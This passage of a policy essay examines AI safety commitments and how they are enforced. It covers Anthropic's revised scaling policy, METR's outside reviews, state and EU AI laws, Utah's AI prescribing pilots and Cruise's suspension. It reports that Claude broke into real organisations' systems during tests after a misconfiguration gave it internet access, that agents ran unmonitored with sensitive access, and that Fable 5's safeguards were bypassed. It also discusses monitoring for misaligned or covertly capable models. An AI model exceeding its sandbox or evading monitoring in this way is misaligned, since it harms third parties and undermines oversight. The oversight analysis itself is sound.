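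Much of the rest of Anthropic's policy requires only reporting. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It promises either to keep the safeguards described in a report or to record noteworthy changes to them, generally in a later report. Anthropic can therefore comply with this part of the policy by dropping a safeguard and saying so, although it should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

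Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because the danger to society depends on every developer, so a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The commitments made no exception for what competitors do.

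### The case against fixed commitments

Anthropic's revisions are decent evidence that detailed promises become outdated. The first version specified how much computing power to use when testing a model and how large a safety margin to leave below each threshold. Anthropic later dropped both numbers because research had moved beyond the methods and nobody could say what the right margin was. A company still bound to its 2023 tests might now be measuring the wrong things. The threshold for automated research has changed at least twice since February 2026, and Anthropic admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

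In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky argues that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. In its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI also favours the rewrite, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

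These arguments support changing the tests and the list of controls more than they support dropping the duty to stop. Regulators often change how an obligation must be met while keeping the obligation itself. When FDA replaces a study requirement with a revised one, the company must still do a study. Anthropic could have kept requiring a fixed result, such as acceptably low risk, and left itself free to decide how to reach it. Version 2.0 had already moved toward this approach.

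The argument about competitors does not depend on ageing and must be judged separately. It is strongest if a rival would carry on and the public would be worse off as a result, which is difficult to show in advance. Every competing company can also make the same argument about the others. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

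### Safeguards that were not running

Safety filters have to work every day, unlike a drug trial, which is finished once. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk, though to no more than "low". Anthropic's policy relies on these filters for the first threat on its list and commits the company to maintaining or improving them. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the public learned of it only after most of a year had passed.

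Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the same risk report described agents that had worked unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards Anthropic relies on for models used inside the company.

Isolation also failed during hacking tests of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude was also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released models, as is usual in such tests.

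Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the model did. The search missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Staff found that batch in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for METR's visit revealed the gap in Anthropic's investigation before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

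NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of all answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and for Claude the figure was one in three. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. If that caused the errors, people who use Claude through those products may also lack the protection. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website, which suggests the safeguards made little difference even when active.

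### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. It reviewed the company's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from misaligned models (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) at "very low". METR later said, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that this section of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was also a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

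*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is probably the fullest public outside assessment of Anthropic's safeguards against misalignment. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions before publication.

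Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

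This matters because Anthropic has not promised to keep its models' capabilities limited, and its business is to make each model more capable than the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow. METR's agreement might therefore not extend to the next model, even if Anthropic kept every safeguard unchanged.

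METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its reviewers lowered their opinion of the monitoring after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but people who read only the public version could not have known that it gave too favourable a view.

### More access, and more redaction

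METR soon looked more closely at a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

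METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but suggested that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". In the public version of the risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

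The estimate is too close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and too uncertain, to show clearly whether a model has crossed it. METR's best guess for October was that models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold affects how much checking the company faces. Unless the trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic's policy requires one only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold and its officers, board or trust judge that the public report leaves out important information.

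Readers can't check METR's work very far either. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This worry is reasonable, and faster progress by competitors could also make AI development less safe. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

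In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. He cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that by mid-October six METR staff had company hardware and desks, and access to internal tools and systems close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Under this arrangement Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

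Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with anyone there, but it does not bar friends of employees.

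METR has less power than bank supervisors, who can issue binding orders. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had that power and still let serious faults stay open for years. METR can only publish its findings, but it has published criticism of Anthropic, and the fourth break-in came to light because Anthropic had to prepare records for METR. This is real verification, though it depends on Anthropic continuing to allow it.

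### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check routinely that the safeguards exist.

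Because the company still writes the conditions, a law that punishes broken promises gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both the separate framework and the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

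Vague wording can also protect a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with "high" cybersecurity capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. English planners check that a condition is "precise" before relying on it.

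New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the largest.

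Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will be required even if the company has not invited an auditor and no one has complained.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and, in many cases, must let independent evaluators test their models. The AI Office can also demand documents and test models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company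 with billions in revenue, the maximum fine is much larger than either state's.

No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how strict the regulators will be, because the EU's enforcement powers had been in effect for only four months and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

### Proposals for independent auditors

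In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a general system of outside checks in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that having companies publish more information is not enough, because they have legitimate reasons to keep many details secret and interpreting those details takes expertise.

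They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how thorough a check was. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. METR's October review, based on one document, would rank near the bottom of any such scale. Its embedded staff could reach a higher level, because they may be able to see for themselves whether a filter is running.

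Anthropic promises a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time and informed the board without learning whether the classifiers had a gap. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also examine the systems.

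The main practical obstacle is a shortage of auditors. Anthropic notes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review and calls its own efforts an experiment. Illinois will need auditors who understand advanced AI and do not depend on the companies they audit for their income. Some accounting firms repeatedly fail reviews by the regulator that inspects their audits, and AI auditors do not yet have a comparable regulator.

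## AI systems that governments admit on conditions

Governments have also begun to set conditions for AI systems that developers can't loosen on their own. Utah lets AI programs renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, write new ones for acne. California licenses driverless cars, New York City requires audits of hiring software, and the White House has set minimum practices for AI that federal agencies use. Enforcement was strongest in California, where regulators took the robotaxi company Cruise off the road within weeks of a crash because another agency had told them what Cruise had left out. New York City relied on complaints and received two in two years. The US government tests the most capable general-purpose models before release only if the developer agrees, although in June 2026 it forced one off the market without a published test.

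### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to set aside a state rule for an individual company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the relevant profession agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of these exemptions is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

The office signed its first clinical agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, and the pilot began in January 2026. Doctronic's AI can renew a clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or label, looks up the current prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not change a dose, start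 a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, loosens oversight of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

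Doctronic must measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves a request and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. But the agreement sets no minimum for any of these measures, so, read literally, it lets the first phase end at the 250th patient however badly the AI has performed.

State officials read it more strictly, writing in April 2026 that Doctronic had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase could start. The office says starting that phase needs its approval. It has changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is a clear improvement, since 250 renewals of blood pressure pills would reveal little about how the AI handles blood thinners. The formulary (the list of drugs the AI may renew) has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to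 check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the whole list has advanced to the second phase. The office also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

The office says that a tool "ordinarily" must reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians, and that it publishes these standards. Doctronic's agreement contains no such number. Officials may well have one in mind, but outsiders could not use the agreement to show that the office had let the company proceed too early.

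### The first five months

Utah published results from Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, TechTarget reports.

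Doctronic's proposal to the state had cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Doctronic's chief executive was one of the researchers. Renewing a prescription is a different task from planning urgent care, and agreement may have been defined differently for each. Still, a regulator relying on the company's evidence would have expected about 99 percent agreement, and the actual rate was 91 percent on a task the company had described as routine.

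If the same rates held in the second phase, the AI would send about 720 renewals straight to pharmacies for every 1,000 requests, and a physician reviewing them later would object to about 65. That may be less bad than it sounds, because two physicians would also disagree about some renewals, but the results don't include a comparison between physicians. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or "minor-to-moderate risk".

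Doctronic supplied those ratings, and the physicians who made them work for the company. A company doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to agree with it, which would raise the agreement rate. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the state had begun its own independent review. State law requires the office to audit companies during a pilot, and the office says it verifies the key figures. Until it publishes that review, the 91 percent figure remains the company's own evidence of its performance.

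A third party tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

The state knew much less about whether the pilot helped anyone. It had anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages, but it had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and leave most measures of benefit until later phases. That order is sensible for protecting patients, but it left little time to measure benefits. Doctronic's twelve months began when the parties signed in October 2025, about ten weeks before launch, and the pilot was still in its first phase when the May results came out. The office was therefore likely to have little evidence of the benefits that had justified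 the pilot when it decided whether to extend it.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

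The second point is a good answer to a request for suspension in the first phase, because a doctor reviews every decision and the AI does little unsupervised prescribing. But it applies only to the present phase, and the board was mainly worried about what the AI would do without that review. Officials offered to show the board the agreement rates and other pilot data as they came in. The board is advisory, so it can object to the next phase but can't block it.

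The board set up an AI working group that now sees proposals before the state approves them, which gives the board some influence over later pilots. The office also plans to have third-party evaluators vet new proposals, so later applicants will face some of the checks before approval that Doctronic faced after launch.

The federal position is less settled. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), both state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. Utah waived the state requirements, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The Utah office says its agreements affect only state law. If the FDA did intervene, a company that had met all of Utah's conditions could still have to stop.

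### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health start patients on a new drug. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

These counts don't include the most useful part of the arrangement, a required result. The office says that before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, their agreement with the AI must reach 95 percent and the AI must have missed no "hard stops". A hard stop is a fact about the patient that must block the prescription or send the case to a doctor, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. Even after meeting both requirements, Nolla has to apply to move to the next stage.

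| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | A physician reviews each one, now for 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | Physicians approve each one, for the first 100 patients |
| Next stage | Physicians review every decision afterwards, for 1,000 patients | Physicians review decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
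| Long term | Monthly review of 5–10% | Review of a sample |
| Published result needed to leave the first stage | No number | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91 percent would fall short of Nolla's 95, though the two companies may not calculate agreement in the same way.

The state describes some details differently from Bruce. It says that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the 95 percent must be sustained over "hundreds of cases", so the 100 patients are presumably a minimum. It describes the final sample as monthly, covering at least 10 percent of cases. These differences matter for checking compliance because a company could meet one version and breach the other.

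The number of cases matters too. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have a reason for a hard stop, and the AI catches all of them. A system that misses a quarter of such patients would still have more than a 5 percent chance of catching all 10. With 30 such patients among 300, a perfect score would make a miss rate above 10 percent unlikely. Asking for hundreds of cases is therefore much better than asking for 100, but a rare and serious reason to stop might not appear even among hundreds.

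The low stakes make this easier to accept. Nolla's AI can choose only from first-line creams and gels, and it may not prescribe pills. A patient can ask for a free consultation with a human doctor at any hour. The office says it demands more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. That seems the right way to decide how much evidence can wait until after approval.

Nolla also has a commercial reason to want the first stage to go well. It charges from $4.99 a month, which would hardly pay for two physicians to check every prescription indefinitely. A wetland bank similarly can't earn much until an inspector is satisfied and the Army Corps of Engineers releases its next credits. In both cases, the seller might try to influence the inspection, so it matters who the physicians work for. The office calls them "independent" without explaining whether that means independent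 of Nolla or only of each other.

### What Utah can do about a breach

If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement is void and the ordinary licensing rules apply again. The office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Under the version of the state law in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, a company that breaks the terms "may be immediately removed" and faces the usual civil and criminal penalties.

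Utah is in a stronger position than most regulators in the earlier cases were. FDA needed more than seven months of formal procedure to withdraw Pepaxto, and the Federal Reserve was still drafting an agreement when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Utah only has to send a notice, because it never gave the company a licence that it would have to revoke.

For the acne pilot, the office also has a lesser sanction that it should find easier to use. The company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance. The company can keep serving patients while it fixes the fault, so officials don't have to choose between ignoring a problem and closing the service. The sanction depends on the company reporting its own failures, but outside auditors are also supposed to examine records of the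 AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, which could reveal a failure the company missed or kept quiet about.

Some of Nolla's obligations are preconditions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), it had to submit its terms of service for review before launch, and those terms may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI causes. The office also requires companies to carry insurance for AI-related risks, or to self-insure, before they enrol a patient. A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, so an injured patient can sue the physician as well as the software company.

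Every agreement also expires. The first term can't exceed 12 months, and the office says it can grant up to two one-year extensions. Nolla's term began when its AI became available to customers, so it won't lose weeks to preparation as Doctronic did. If a term ends without an extension, the old rule applies again and the company has to stop, even if officials do nothing. An FDA approval, by contrast, continues until somebody ends it. But the Utah agreements don't make an extension depend on a particular result, so an office that was pleased with a pilot could extend it on weak evidence.

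KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's AI was prescribing for some patients by October. That is too recent to show whether the state will hold the company to the 95 percent standard.

### Cruise and California's driverless cars

California has had more time to try out its conditions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and putting them into commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Companies that test driverless cars must report any collision within ten days, and federal regulators separately require crash reports.

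In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV obtained the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

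Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, concluded that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud because, by the firm's account, they were relying on the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Even by this account, which is more favorable to Cruise, the company knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and didn't tell the agency that licensed it.

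The fines came more slowly than the suspension. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with the state commission. It also paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted submitting a false report. The total was about $2.1 million, which was small for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension came 22 days after the crash and stopped the service at once. Cruise never again carried passengers in California without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, partly for other reasons, including cost and competition.

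The DMV could act quickly because it had the power to suspend a permit before hearing the company's objections. It was also lucky that the other agency mentioned the dragging. Otherwise, the DMV might have gone on relying on what it had seen at the meeting. A duty to report is a weak check when the regulator has no other way of finding out what happened. Cruise's separate duty to report crashes to the federal government didn't help here, because Cruise left the dragging out of those reports too.

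Smaller breaches were harder to punish. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a car run by Waymo, another robotaxi company, for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, state law has let officers send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The law sets no fine for a notice, but the notices should give the DMV a record of violations that doesn't come from the companies. In April 2025, the DMV also proposed rules that would let it limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather its cars may drive in. Like Utah's return to full physician review, such limits would let the regulator respond to faults that don't justify taking every car off the road.

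### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, sets a clear condition but has been enforced very little. Since July 2023, an employer that uses software to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

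The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city requires the employer to publish that ratio but doesn't set a minimum, so in the terms used for the IMF's loans, the condition covers an action and not a result. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 could comply fully with this law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

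Few employers seem to have done even that much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment and lets employers decide whether their own tools do. A company with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem that EPA's blank compliance histories share.

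The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the responsible city agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

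The auditors called these potential violations, so some might turn out to be lawful. But employers' secrecy can't explain the gap between one and 17, since both teams looked at the same companies. Complaints were unlikely to work well because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software was involved, and the notice that should have told them is one of the things employers had failed to post.

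### AI that federal agencies use

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set conditions for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memo M-25-21. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether somebody gets a benefit. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices. They must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it once it is in use, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements is supposed to stop using the system.

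This rule carries a strict sanction, loss of the tool, but the agency applies the rule to itself. Its chief AI officer can waive any of the practices after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical work. The officer must review waivers every year and report them to OMB. Limited pilot programmes can also be exempt.

The agency also decides whether a system is high-impact. The memo lists uses presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude that a particular system with a listed use doesn't meet the definition. New York employers can similarly conclude that the rules they face don't cover a particular system. An agency's report that all its high-impact systems comply is hard to assess without knowing which systems it left out and why.

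Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI, which help outsiders see what is in use. An entry recording that staff have tested a system is only the agency's own account. OMB can ask for proof, but the memo doesn't require an independent body to review the test before the system goes live. The closest parallel is US environmental review, where an agency building a road would also check whether it had dug the settling ponds.

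### What say the government has over frontier models

No US law requires a company to get federal approval before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models whose developers agree to it. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release and assess them afterwards. It had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

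CAISI says its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. That is useful verification by a body that doesn't depend on the developers for money. But a count of 40 evaluations doesn't show how many models did badly, or whether any company delayed a release because of the results. Evaluation under these agreements also isn't a precondition for release, because a developer can release its model whatever the result.

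In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little to assess models systematically. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year and make the vetting compulsory.

The government can still stop a model in other ways. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton writes that the order did not follow a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models, and points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, faced nothing comparable.

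The government later lifted the restrictions. According to Sexton, it did not explain why or say what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe. Anthropic may have fixed the fault, and officials may have checked the fix in private, but if so, nobody else can tell what the condition was or whether the company is still meeting it. By contrast, when the Corps suspended credit sales at a Florida wetland bank over exotic plants, the reason for the suspension and the inspection that ended it were both on record.

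The Fable 5 case is the closest public example of a frontier model returning to the market on conditions. No US release is publicly known to have gone ahead on stated conditions that the government later confirmed were met. The testing agreements allow assessment after release, so CAISI could confirm compliance if a developer accepted conditions and let CAISI publish the outcome.

Giving the government a formal veto has risks. Carvao warns that safety reviews could turn into a licensing system open to political interference, and notes that China already requires security assessments for many public AI services as part of a wider system of information control. Reviews could also be slow. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has argued that they should take a few days or weeks. But the June directive suggests that current law doesn't prevent political interference. Officials can already suspend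 a model, and without a published test or standard, its developer has no way to show that the suspension should be lifted.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would rely on government-licensed private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the developers would pay the auditors, and that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should go ahead. The auditors would regularly give the government information, but a model could still reach the public before anyone had used that information or the secretary's powers.

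## How much credit a promised mitigation deserves

A promised safeguard should lower a regulator's estimate of harm, but by less than the company says, because some safeguards arrive late or never. A small model shows how much less, and also that a promise is seldom a good reason to approve something that isn't worth having without the safeguard. The exceptions are cases where approval helps produce the safeguard or where use reveals how large the harm is.

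### One promise under five policies

Suppose a company wants to run an AI system for 24 months. The system does 10 units of harm a month without a safeguard and 2 with it. The company promises the safeguard by the end of month 3. The safeguard has a 50 percent chance of arriving then, a 30 percent chance of arriving at the end of month 15, and a 20 percent chance of never arriving. These numbers are all invented and are not estimates for any real regime.

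A regulator that takes the company's promise at face value expects three months at 10 units of harm and 21 months at 2, for a total of 72. But the total is 168 if the safeguard arrives at month 15 and 240 if it never does. Weighting these totals by their odds gives an expected harm of 134.4 units under open-ended approval, nearly twice the 72 implied by the promise.

The regulator could instead add an expiry clause, which ends the approval after month 6 unless someone has verified that the safeguard works. The company can return once the safeguard works. If that happens at month 15, the system runs for six months at 10 units, stops for nine months, and then runs for nine months at 2 units, for a total of 78. Officials might also waive the expiry half the time. Another option is to not let the system run at all until the safeguard works.

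| Policy | Harm if on time | Harm if at month 15 | Harm if never | Expected harm | Expected months of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise taken at face value | 72 | ignored | ignored | 72 | 24 |
| Open-ended conditional approval | 72 | 168 | 240 | 134.4 | 24 |
| Expiry at month 6, enforced | 72 | 78 | 60 | 71.4 | 17.7 |
| Expiry at month 6, waived half the time | 72 | 123 | 150 | 102.9 | 20.85 |
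| Safeguard as a precondition | 42 | 18 | 0 | 26.4 | 13.2 |

Without a safeguard, the system would cause 240 units of harm. The company's promise implies a reduction of 168 units, but the expected reduction under open-ended approval is 105.6, so the promise deserves about 63 percent of the credit the company claims for it. That is higher than the 50 percent chance that the safeguard arrives on time because a late safeguard still prevents some harm.

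### The months without a safeguard

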